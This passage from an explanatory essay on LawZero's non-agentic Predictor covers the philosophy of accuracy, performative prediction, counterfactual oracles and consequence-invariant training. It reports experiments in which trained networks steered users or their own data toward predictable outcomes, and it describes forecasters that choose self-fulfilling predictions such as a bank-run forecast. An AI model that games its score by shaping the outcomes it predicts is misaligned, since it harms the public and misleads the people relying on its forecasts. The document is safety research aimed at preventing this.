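If Emily wants only accuracy, she should deny that there is a child in plain view. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe", and it works because ten perfect predictions outweigh one large error. With only three children in the summerhouse, believing that the child is there would carry an inaccuracy penalty of 0.75, less than the penalty for denying it, so she should turn the bribe down. Konek and Levinstein note that Emily would not gain from this particular bribe on every measure of accuracy, but that someone can construct a bribe that works for any given measure.

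### Holding the facts fixed

Konek and Levinstein answer that we can evaluate either Emily's *act* of adopting some credences or the *state* of having them. In both cases we average the error of the candidate credences *p* over the ways the world might be, *w*:

- for the act, the sum of (probability of *w* if she adopts *p*) × (error of *p* in *w*)
- for the state, the sum of (probability of *w*) × (error of *p* in *w*)

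The formula for the act uses probabilities that change with the candidate we are scoring, while the formula for the state uses the same probabilities for every candidate. The next table scores three sets of credences against each of the two situations Emily could bring about.

| | Child on the grass, 50% for each of the others | No child on the grass, 100% for each of the others | Child on the grass, 100% for each of the others |
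|---|---|---|---|
| **Emily believed her eyes** | 2.5 | 6 | 5 |
| **Emily took the bribe** | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Someone trying to bring about accurate beliefs compares the 2.5 in the top row with the 1 in the bottom row, and takes the bribe. Konek and Levinstein compare credences only within a row. In the top row, no other credences would beat believing her eyes. In the bottom row, Emily could improve her score from 1 to 0 if she also believed that there is a child on the grass. On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to prefer some other credences to her own. So Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe, even though taking it makes her more accurate.

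Once Emily has convinced herself that the grass is empty, she expects her credences to have no error. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate error using the chances that her evidence establishes, even where her credences differ from them. They admit that this rule isn't fully general, since a bribe could also reward false beliefs about the chances. An auditor of AI systems would face a similar difficulty, because a network that gives obviously false answers could still rate them as excellent. The auditor would need evidence other than those ratings.

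Only the evaluation of states should matter for rational belief, because choosing acts for the accuracy they produce is ordinary practical reasoning by someone who wants accuracy, as other people want money. Konek and Levinstein point out that we can score any act by the accuracy it produces, including building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary. But leaving the diary shut doesn't make you epistemically irrational.

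Two more of Greaves's cases involve beliefs that affect their own truth, as published forecasts sometimes do.

| Case | How belief affects the facts | Best for producing accuracy | Rational with the facts held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imps | Denying one child brings out ten others | 0 for the visible child | 1 for the visible child |
| Leap | Bob's chance of clearing a chasm equals his credence that he will | 0 or 1 | Any credence |
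| Promotion | Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Leap, a credence of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, while credences of 0 and 1 are certain to be perfectly accurate. But every credence Bob could adopt matches the chance it creates, so with the facts held fixed, he has no reason to prefer another to the one he has. Konek and Levinstein also consider a boss who is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below one half and certain not to otherwise. They accept that every credence she could have is then irrational, and they attribute this to the way the world is.

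### Why fit the facts, if not for accuracy?

Carr agrees that beliefs should match the world instead of molding it, but argues that this means giving up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can. If your prior, given this information, puts success at 50%, Bayes' rule tells you to be 50% confident. To be sure of perfect accuracy, you would have to be certain of success or certain of failure. But the teacher's information favors neither, and Carr finds it strange that the same evidence could support certainty either way and nothing in between.

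Scoring credences by their distance from the chances rather than the truth doesn't solve the problem. Carr imagines that the chance will always be 0.5 away from your credence, unless your credence is 0.79, in which case the chance will also be 0.79. Only a credence of 0.79 would match the chance, but that is no evidence that success is 79% likely.

A worse problem arises in a variant based on work by the philosopher Michael Caie, in which you will manage the handstand if and only if your credence in success is at most 0.5. The most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which makes success certain and gives a total error of 0.25. Credences of 0.5 in each would give an error of 0.5. So an agent that maximizes its accuracy can end up with credences that aren't probabilities, because they don't add up to 1.

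Separating states from acts may not be enough to rescue the aim of accuracy. The philosopher James Joyce had proposed a similar separation for Caie's cases. Carr replies that in the original handstand case, certainty of success is a perfectly good state once you have adopted it. The problem is jumping to certainty from 50% without evidence. Konek and Levinstein's account has the same limitation. The handstand case is essentially Leap, where they permit any credence, so holding the facts fixed allows the 50% that Bayes' rule requires but doesn't explain why you should choose it.

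Carr also objects that fixing the facts means scoring beliefs in situations where nobody has them. The 6 in Emily's table, for example, is the score for denying that the visible child is there in a world where the other ten toss coins, but if she had denied it, all ten would have come out. Carr concludes that such scores apply to credences as mathematical objects rather than to anyone's state of mind, so they need a justification that doesn't appeal to the aim of accuracy.

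Konek and Levinstein answer a related objection, which they credit to Carr, by comparing forming beliefs to buying a present. One sure way to give your partner a present she wants is to buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. Finding out what she already wants is less certain to succeed, but it is what you should do. Similarly, they say, rational rules of belief are good means to accuracy *in the right way*, by fitting beliefs to the world.

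Carr could fairly reply that the argument now depends mostly on the phrase "in the right way," which accuracy alone doesn't explain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to derive all the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy. It matters less for LawZero, because a training loss scores mathematical objects. The loss can compare a candidate network's outputs with stored records whether or not anyone releases the network. A designer can use the score without showing that it captures what makes people rational.

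### Trading one belief for another

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to treating accuracy as something "to be promoted" the way some moral theories promote happiness. Those theories may allow harm to one person if others benefit enough. Similarly, a theory that promotes true belief allows a false belief if it leads to enough true ones.

In Berker's version of an older example, an atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious organization that funds only believers. The scientist is a bad liar, so getting the grant would require sincerely believing in God, but the funded research would produce many true beliefs. Berker thinks these true beliefs clearly give the scientist no epistemic justification for believing in God. That justification depends on the evidence about God, regardless of the accuracy of other beliefs. Berker calls this the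 *separateness of propositions*.

One might respond by ruling out accuracy gained through a belief's causal effects, or by counting only the accuracy of present beliefs. Berker objects that both restrictions seem designed to avoid the counterexample, and that they still allow some bad trades. For example, exactly one of three plausible statements might be false, with no way to tell which. If each true belief earns a point and each false one loses a point, believing all three earns 1 point and suspending judgment earns none.

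That last example is no longer persuasive if beliefs come in degrees. A credence of two thirds in each statement gives a total squared error of 0.67, while certainty about all three gives an error of 1. The Predictor reports probabilities, so a suitable scoring rule would not reward it for accepting the contradiction. LawZero also doesn't need a philosophical motive for excluding causal effects, because a designer's worry about those effects is reason enough to exclude them.

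Berker's worry applies to network training in a milder form. Training usually averages the loss over many records, and a network of limited size may do worse on a rare disease in order to do better on common ones. That would be a weakness in a guardrail, but it differs from the scientist's trade because the gain in accuracy doesn't come from changing what happens.

*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes another option for supporters of the aim of truth. They can say that we ought to believe what fits the evidence because doing so gives us the best chance of reaching the truth. This is usually good advice, but not in Emily's case, since she can predict that ignoring her evidence will make her more accurate overall.

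### When beliefs and actions reduce the same quantity

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is meant to explain belief and action together. It describes an animal as reducing *F*, the quantity that Bayes' rule minimizes, which is the sum of a belief's distance from the prior and its misfit to the data. The animal can reduce *F* by revising its beliefs or by acting to change the data it receives.

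Suppose a lizard's built-in model assigns a 99% probability to being warm. A sensor in its skin signals "cold" 5% of the time when the lizard is warm and 90% of the time when it is cold. The sensor now signals "cold". If the lizard keeps its prior, *F* is 2.97. Revising its belief to the posterior, a 15% probability of being cold, lowers *F* only to 2.84. If it crawls onto a sunny rock and the sensor switches to "warm", *F* can fall to 0.06.

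Acting helps far more here, but only because the model was so confident of warmth to begin with. The 99% isn't a summary of how warm the lizard has been lately. It works like an item on the shopping list, and the lizard moves until the world matches it. (The control-as-inference methods described earlier treat a wished-for success as evidence in much the same way.)

Critics object that an animal that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing is easier to predict. Friston and colleagues reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. If its model gives an hour of darkness and silence a probability of 1%, the surprise of that hour is −log 0.01, or 4.6. Suppose the other 99% is spread evenly over 20 kinds of outdoor scene. Each has a surprise of only about 3.0, so going outside is less surprising even though it is harder to predict what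 will happen there. Later versions of the theory also give weight to the information an action is expected to provide, which adds a reason to explore.

The reply about expectations works as long as the animal doesn't learn to expect the dark. If it updated freely on its experience, a few weeks in the dark room would make darkness the least surprising thing. Its prior expectations of light and food must therefore not fully adjust to the evidence, which makes them close to preferences.

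Active inference is good evidence for the critics' claim that a formula for inference can also drive action. But the formula drives action there because the animal can change its data, and the Predictor's dataset is supposed to stay fixed during training.

### Two different targets

The instruction "be accurate" can therefore mean either of two things:

- *Respond to the evidence*: give the credences with the lowest expected error, using the same probabilities for the facts whichever credences are under consideration.
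- *Bring about accurate beliefs*: do whatever leads to the lowest expected error, including anything that changes the facts or the evidence.

In the wet lawn example, either rain or a sprinkler could have wet the grass. A system that responds to the evidence puts the chance of rain at 69%, and its average squared error over all mornings, wet and dry, is about 0.075. If someone disconnected the sprinkler, a wet lawn would always mean rain, and the average error would drop to about 0.020. This gives a system trying to bring about accurate beliefs a reason to disconnect the sprinkler, but not a system that responds to the evidence, for which a disconnected sprinkler would just be another fact to take into account.

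Acting to improve one's beliefs is often harmless, as when someone puts a rain gauge on the lawn or a scientist runs an experiment. LawZero gives up the benefits of such actions. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the Scientist AI to average over them, with no drive to run the experiment that would distinguish them. People would have to notice that the experiment was worth doing and then do it, so the system may not learn things that a more active one would.

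The philosophers' argument has a gap when applied to a machine. Konek and Levinstein say that epistemic rationality concerns which states to be in, "not what to do". But a Predictor gives answers, and giving an answer is an action. The forecaster who says 85% to get people to carry umbrellas may still believe 69%. So the Predictor's answers have the same direction of fit as beliefs only if they simply report its estimates.

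### Whether responding to the evidence is a goal

Emily's case also provides the kind of test that was missing for the umbrella forecasts, because we can change the rule the other ten children follow without changing anything about the child on the grass. Suppose each of the ten now comes out with a chance of (1 + *x*)/2, so that a higher credence in the visible child makes the others more likely to come out. An agent trying to bring about accurate beliefs would switch its credence in the visible child from 0 to 1, because that now gives a total error of zero. An agent that responds to the evidence would have a credence of 1 under either rule. It would revise its credences about the other ten, but only because the new rule changes how likely they are to come out.

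Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, only the agent that switches treats its belief about the visible child as a means to something. The result is the same under LawZero's definition, because an agent that responds to the evidence doesn't favour any outcome on the grass or in the summerhouse. We can still say that it has the goal of getting the answer right, in the sense that a calculator has the goal of getting the sum right, but this goal gives it no reason to bring children out of a summerhouse or disconnect a sprinkler.

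It is hard to tell whether a trained network has learned to aim at truth or at an outcome. When its answers can't affect the facts or the evidence, both aims lead to the same credences, so a perfect score on old records is equally good evidence for either.

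## Predictions that change what they predict

The two aims lead to different answers once people read a forecast and act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their first example, a bank judges that an applicant may default on a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where the police patrol.

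A forecast can affect people even if they have doubts about it. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers an owner deciding whether to build a factory when the Federal Reserve predicts a recession. Even an owner who knows that such predictions can be self-fulfilling has reason to hold back, because other owners will probably trust the prediction and hold back too. Similarly, depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect others to do so.

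### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose an AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a local bank this month, and a newspaper prints the forecast. If the paper prints no forecast, the chance is 20%. If it prints a figure below 50%, depositors relax and the chance falls to 10%. If it prints 50% or more, they hurry to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98%.

Only two forecasts are still correct after people have read them, 10% and 98%. Each is a *fixed point*, a forecast that equals the chance it brings about. An honest forecaster could publish either one, but the two would score very differently.

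| Printed forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 98% | 0.0725 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

A system that picks the forecast with the best expected score will print 98% and cause the run. It doesn't need to care about banks to do this, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one, and printing 98% makes the run nearly certain. If the second fixed point were 60%, its expected error would be 0.24, so the system would print 10% and calm everyone down. In the table, a forecast of 75% also scores better than the accurate forecast of 10%, even though it is wrong by 23 percentage points.

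*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example in which the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast. Its fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has a lower expected error, 0.054, so the best-scoring forecast is both harmful and false.

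### Retraining and fixed points

When a model's data shift, developers usually retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealized form of retraining called *repeated risk minimization*, in which developers release a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to it, and repeat.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. If publishing a forecast *p* makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2*p*, then a forecast of 70% makes the chance 74%. The next model forecasts 74%, which makes the chance 74.8%, and the forecasts soon settle at the fixed point, 75%. They call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes that follow its own forecasts would leave it unchanged.

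A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected error when we include its own influence on the outcome. For the coin, the optimal forecast is 83.3% heads, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The expected squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the fixed point. Exaggerating the forecast adds a little error but removes more by making the coin more predictable.

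These two ideas closely match the two readings of "be accurate". Each round of retraining changes the model while holding the data fixed, much as Konek and Levinstein hold the facts fixed when they compare sets of credences. Finding the performative optimum involves letting the forecast and the facts change together, as Emily does when she takes the bribe in Greaves's case.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. Without those conditions, it may never converge. If there are several fixed points, the result can also depend on the starting point. In the bank example, retraining converges to a forecast of 10% if it starts at 20%, but to 98% if it starts at 60%. Retraining can therefore cause a bank run even though it does not select for bank runs.

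Stable models can also be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points arrive at the model with the *highest* expected error, once we count the model's influence. The paper proposes optimizing accuracy with that influence included. This suits someone who wants accurate forecasts and doesn't mind how the world changes, but in the bank example it leads to the run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes finding a stable point as the first algorithmic goal and lists refinements such as slowing retraining to prevent large jumps.

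### What scoring rules reward

Using a proper scoring rule doesn't by itself solve the problem, because such rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work has kept it.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events. Chan's model also allows for audits and includes a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues then examined the problem more generally and proved that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the true belief gets the best score), there are cases where the single fixed point is not the best forecast. Under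 fairly mild conditions on how forecasts influence events, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Suppose changing a forecast by one percentage point changes the chance of the event by at most a fifth of a point. With two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 10 points. The forecast has this much influence on the coin, and the best-scoring forecast there was wrong by 6.7 points.

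Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random ways for a forecast to influence events and got results for 948 of them. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10, about the same as wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These were simple linear models, so the figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

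If there are two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability being forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

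Even the special rules favour some fixed points, always either the highest or the lowest. A designer who knew that bank runs were bad could choose a rule that favours the lowest, but that would put a preference about bank runs into the score. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider methods that hold the probabilities constant while choosing the forecast, as retraining does. These methods can lead to honest forecasts without favouring any fixed point, so which one the forecasts reach depends on accidents such as the starting point.

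### Whether a predictor would choose its forecast

A score that favours the harmful forecast is dangerous only if some process looks for high-scoring forecasts and takes their influence into account. People on AI safety forums have argued since at least 2011 that any sufficiently strong predictor would do this. Its forecasts help cause later events, so an accurate model of the world has to include the predictor. For example, the chance of a bank run depends on the forecast it gives, so it has to find a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. On this view, a machine that only applies Bayes' rule could end up with an implicit goal of making the world match its predictions.

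Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a start-up building a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. An intern worries that its answers will move share prices and votes, and that it will often have several valid predictions to choose from. The boss suggests choosing at random. The intern replies that they can't leave the fate of companies and nations to a coin toss, and wants to teach the machine human values so it can choose the best future. LawZero is trying to avoid building a system that chooses between futures in this way.

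A common reply is that predictors don't choose. Developers fit a model to past observations and then apply it to new questions. If some part of the network distorted a forecast to influence readers, the forecast would fit the old records less well, and the next training step would weaken that part. The forecast's later effects on the world couldn't offset the worse fit, because the records are already fixed. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, this kind of training doesn't optimize for the performative optimum, so we can't infer from that optimum what a trained network will do.

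The reply seems right about training on old records, but it doesn't show that the finished system will avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, answered Demski by imagining a predictor that does not recognize itself in the world it models. A follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how even such a predictor could reach a fixed point. The predictor treats its last forecast as another event in the news. If its operators keep asking the same question, it takes its previous answer into account each time, until its answers stop changing. It might even predict this process and give the final answer immediately.

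The critics also have to explain how a predictor would come to prefer one fixed point over another. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways this could happen even if developers never train a model on the effects of its forecasts:

- The model might search for high-scoring forecasts, because someone designed it to or because it learned to.
- Some other kind of selection might favour models whose forecasts make the world more predictable, such as competition between companies.
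- A model trained on old records might carry what it learned into a setting where its forecasts matter.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment of their weights.

### Tests of hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the second of these directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. In their simple tests, a learner can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its own future data, and the designers want only the first.

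In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the most accurate forecast for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step.

Under ordinary training, the learner passed the test and made honest forecasts. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains several networks in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This often caused high failure rates, though the loss was the same. Each training step still used only the current error, but population-based training compared the networks after their forecasts had taken effect, so it was more likely to copy networks that had made their own data easier to predict.

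A second test used reinforcement learning agents that were supposed to consider only their immediate reward. Some still learned to give up reward now for more in later rounds. In a simulation of news recommendation, systems trained with population-based training changed users' interests sooner, faster and by more than systems trained in the ordinary way.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by *context swapping*, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from changes it has made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation. The experiments date from 2020 and used small environments designed to be easy to influence, so we can't infer from them how often large models would behave this way. But they show that we can miss an incentive if we look only at the loss function, and that a developer can introduce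 one just by changing how networks are selected.

Hudson's experiments, published five years later, tested what happens when training explicitly includes the incentive. A network forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user tended to choose the action whose forecast looked best. Training accounted for how the forecasts affected the user's choice. The network's average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. It remained more accurate about the action the user chose, because it was steering the user toward actions with predictable results. The user's satisfaction stopped rising earlier, and at a lower level, than with a method designed to prevent this steering.

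### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed one such method in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In their design, a random device occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle's score depends only on those erased answers. This system is called a *counterfactual oracle* because it is meant to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

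In the bank example, the best answer for a counterfactual oracle is 20%, the chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing. Answering 98% would not improve its score, because only answers that no depositor reads are scored. Each answer must also be scored separately, or the oracle could improve its later scores by using a published answer to make later questions easier.

Removing the incentive to cause a run does not stop the forecast from affecting whether one happens. If the paper prints 20%, the actual chance falls to 10%, so the forecast is wrong but harmless. But if depositors panicked at any figure above 15%, printing 20% would start a run.

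A forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it can still be very useful. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk with ordinary care and a 20% risk with extra care. A counterfactual oracle would answer 90% for these patients, so the hospital would give them extra care. Their actual risk would then be far below the forecast, which is the result the hospital wants. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about a collision alarm that prevents the crashes it predicts.

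The method works less well when people depend on the forecasts. If the newspaper usually prints one, depositors may see a blank space as a bad sign, and the oracle will correctly predict their alarm. If governments relied on the system for economic policy, it might predict the confusion caused by a missing forecast. For a question about the next ten years, erasing one answer isn't enough, because people would ask again the next day. The oracle would have to predict a world in which it gave no answers for ten years, and that world may be very different from the one its users live in.

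Scoring also requires many questions. If the device erases 1% of answers, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scored forecasts. Erasing more would provide more data, but people would get fewer answers, and some of the missing ones might be urgent.

### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The hospital could ask for the risk of death with ordinary care and the risk with extra care. The forecasts then don't have to account for the hospital's reaction, because each question specifies the care given.

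But a predictor that wants a high score can influence which response people choose. If it honestly reports 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care, the hospital gives extra care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it instead reports 90% and 95%, extra care looks harmful and the hospital doesn't give it. The expected squared error falls to 0.09, and nobody finds out that the 95% was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is only one predictor and the user always takes the option that looks best.

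Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If both predictors tell the lie about extra care, they get the same score, so each ends up with zero. If one switches to the truth, and the hospital goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, patients get extra care. The honest predictor then has an expected error of 0.16, and the other, which said 95%, has one of 0.7225, so the honest predictor gains about 0.56. Steering the hospital toward predictable outcomes no longer helps, because it makes the task easier for both.

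Hudson proves that honesty by every predictor is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs. Other equilibria may include false forecasts about options the user doesn't take, but in every equilibrium the user takes the best option. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can work for every user. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

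In the experiments with eight actions, networks trained under the zero-sum rule became more accurate overall, and the simulated user's satisfaction kept rising. Hudson also tried the rule on networks that had already learned to manipulate. The most successful version, which compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, reduced the manipulation faster and further than simply removing the incentive did. The results are encouraging, but so far they come from a toy environment.

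The options also have to be specific enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. A predictor could then influence the diner to order something cheap by forecasting a disappointing meal. More detailed options reduce this influence, and the user can search a thousand of them in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list.

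### Treating the released answer as an intervention

In LawZero's approach, Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer questions that specify the released forecast, such as "What is the chance of a run if the system releases a forecast of 10%?" They treat the release as an intervention, which can change later events but gives no evidence about earlier ones. Each possible release then has one correct probability, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose a fixed point. In the bank example, it should answer 10% when the released forecast is below 50% and 98% otherwise.

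The scaffold then selects which forecast to release. Its consistency constraint requires a released forecast *q* to equal the Predictor's forecast of what will happen if the system releases *q*. The values that satisfy this are the fixed points, 10% and 98%. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them by "explicit, audited criteria", mainly the guardrail's check for harm and a preference for safer answers. If there are none, it can release the value that comes closest to satisfying the constraint.

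This works well for the bank if the list of harms includes bank runs. With no forecast, the odds of a run are 1 to 4. Releasing a forecast of 98% raises them to 49 to 1, which is 196 times as high, so the guardrail would block it. Releasing a forecast of 10% lowers the odds, so the scaffold can print it. The Predictor can identify which forecast would cause a run, but it has no part in choosing between them.

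The hospital example shows a weakness in the rule for cases with no fixed point. A forecast above 70% leads to extra care and a 20% risk of death, while a forecast of 70% or less leads to ordinary care and a 90% risk. No forecast matches its own result. The closest is 70%, which is 20 points too low and leaves these patients without extra care. Hudson points out that a system maximizing its own score would also choose this forecast, and that it leads to the highest mortality. The guardrail might not block this forecast. If patients without a forecast get ordinary care, their risk is 90% whether or not the system releases it.

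The scaffold could avoid this by giving the hospital both conditional forecasts, 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. Hudson's lone predictor could improve its score by misreporting the second figure. LawZero's Predictor should have no such incentive if its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The intervention method depends on that condition, whereas competition between predictors is meant to produce honest forecasts even when the predictors do pursue high scores after release.

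The Predictor's answers about releases that never happen are also hard to check. If the newspaper prints 10%, nobody observes what would have happened if it had printed 98%. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial opportunities for forecasts to affect events and adding the results to the training data. They also assume that the causal mechanisms that governed past events will govern future ones. Both should help with forecasts that resemble earlier ones, but they may help less with the first forecast from a system that millions of people trust, because no past record shows how a whole society reacts to such a forecast.

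### Choosing between two honest forecasts

Some cases remain difficult even if every answer from the Predictor is correct. Suppose a candidate has a 55% chance of winning an election if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 30% would discourage her supporters and lower her chance to 30%, while publishing a forecast of 70% would encourage them and raise it to 70%. Each forecast would match the chance it produces, and both have an expected squared error of 0.21. The guardrail can't distinguish between them unless someone has listed one candidate's victory as a harm.

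The scaffold still needs a rule. Picking the fixed point closest to what would happen without a forecast would mean releasing 70% and raising the candidate's chance by 15 points, even though the rule sounds neutral. Tossing a coin, as the boss in Demski's story suggests, would leave the election partly to chance. LawZero's design allows the system to withhold the forecast, which seems the most modest option. But withholding every forecast with this kind of influence would leave many of the questions people most want to ask unanswered, and once people expect an answer, the system's silence could affect them too.

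LawZero's method moves the choice out of the network and into rules that people can read and dispute. This is an advantage over a system that settles on 98% because bank runs are easy to predict. But whoever writes the rules decides which of two futures the forecast will help bring about, and they can't base that decision on the evidence, because it supports both forecasts equally well.

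## Training that ignores the consequences of predictions

Leaving the choice between futures to readable rules helps only if training hasn't already taught the Predictor to favour one future. LawZero's safeguard is consequence-invariance, which informally means that training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and must predict the team's results at the World Cup. The player can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game. A player scored only on questions about past tournaments would gain nothing by throwing a game.

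Bengio and colleagues apply the condition to the loss, the rule for updating the network's weights, and the rule for choosing among *checkpoints* (copies of the network saved during training). None of these may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers have had, or the effects someone expects or wants them to have.

### What developers may and may not do

| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
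| Rewarding the Predictor when its released answers lead to good outcomes | No |
| Keeping the checkpoint whose published forecasts came true most often | No |
| Adding the results of the Predictor's own answers to its data during the same training run | No |
| Keeping the checkpoint that best fits the original records | Yes |
| Teaching the Predictor to answer questions about what a forecast would cause | Yes |
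| Training a later Predictor on a larger dataset that includes what happened | Yes |

Developers could easily break the second rule by accident, because checking forecasts against events looks like good practice. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training broke it by copying the most successful networks, which spread a tendency to make the future easier to predict.

Fornasiere and colleagues add that the condition rules out training a network for its *anticipated* future performance, as some planning methods do. They want the training signal to be "myopic", measuring only the accuracy of the answer to the current question, given the data at hand. The system may still look things up in a database, but if a learned component chooses the searches, it has to be trained with success defined as a better fit to the posterior.

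The Predictor also has to learn about consequences without being rewarded for them. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the loss into two parts. In the bank example, the first part would fit explanations to old records, including how depositors reacted to earlier news. The second part would train forecasts to agree with those explanations but would be blocked from changing them. Without the block, the network might lower its loss by learning whatever beliefs about depositors made the forecasts easiest to get right. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet worked out whether this construction satisfies the mathematical version of their condition.

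### Reshuffling the future

The mathematical version concerns how a preference about the future would appear in a Predictor's answers. Suppose a council may build a hospital in one of two towns, East or West. The prior gives a 60% chance that the council has approved the budget, and if it has, the two towns are equally likely to get the hospital. There are then three possible worlds: a hospital in East (30%), a hospital in West (30%) and no hospital (40%). The dataset records that the council approved the budget.

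A *reshuffling* swaps possible worlds with one another. LawZero allows only reshufflings that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event they move. Swapping East and West is allowed, but swapping "a hospital in East" with "no hospital" isn't, because it changes the past decision about the budget and exchanges an event with 30% probability for one with 40%.

The definition then applies to three things:

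- A *Predictor* is invariant if it gives the same answer to a question and to the reshuffled question. Here it must give East and West the same probability.
- A *loss* is invariant if it gives the same score to a network and to its mirror image. A network that puts 70% on East must do exactly as well as one that puts 70% on West.
- A *training process* is invariant if it treats the two networks alike at every update. If the first has a 10% chance of moving from 70% to 65% on East, the second must have a 10% chance of moving from 70% to 65% on West.

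LawZero requires the loss and the training process to be invariant, but does not require the Predictor to be invariant at every stage. A network with random starting weights will almost certainly give lopsided answers.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this version of the condition forbids rewarding a network for outcomes. If a developer who owns land in East adds a bonus whenever a published forecast persuades the council to build there, a network whose forecasts favor East scores better than an equally accurate network whose forecasts favor West, so the loss is no longer invariant. The argument covers a standard kind of violation, and they leave the exact relation between the two versions of the condition to future work.

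### Why the exact posterior passes

Write σ for an admissible reshuffling, *D* for the dataset, and *y* and *x* for a statement and its context. By the definition of a posterior, the answer to the reshuffled question is

*P*ₙ(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *P*₀(σ*y* and σ*x* and *D*) / *P*₀(σ*x* and *D*).

The dataset is part of the past, so σ leaves *D* as it was. The event in the numerator is therefore the reshuffled version of "*y* and *x* and *D*", and reshuffling doesn't change an event's prior probability. The same is true of the denominator. The fraction therefore equals

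*P*₀(*y* and *x* and *D*) / *P*₀(*x* and *D*) = *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*),

which is the answer to the original question. For the hospital, both fractions are 0.3/0.6, so each town gets 50%.

The proof is short because the test admits only symmetries of the prior, and conditioning on past records can't break them. The result confirms that Bayes' rule adds no preference between futures that are symmetric under the prior. It doesn't cover how a network behaves before it reaches the posterior, so LawZero also needs a condition on training.

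### A random walk that follows the forecast

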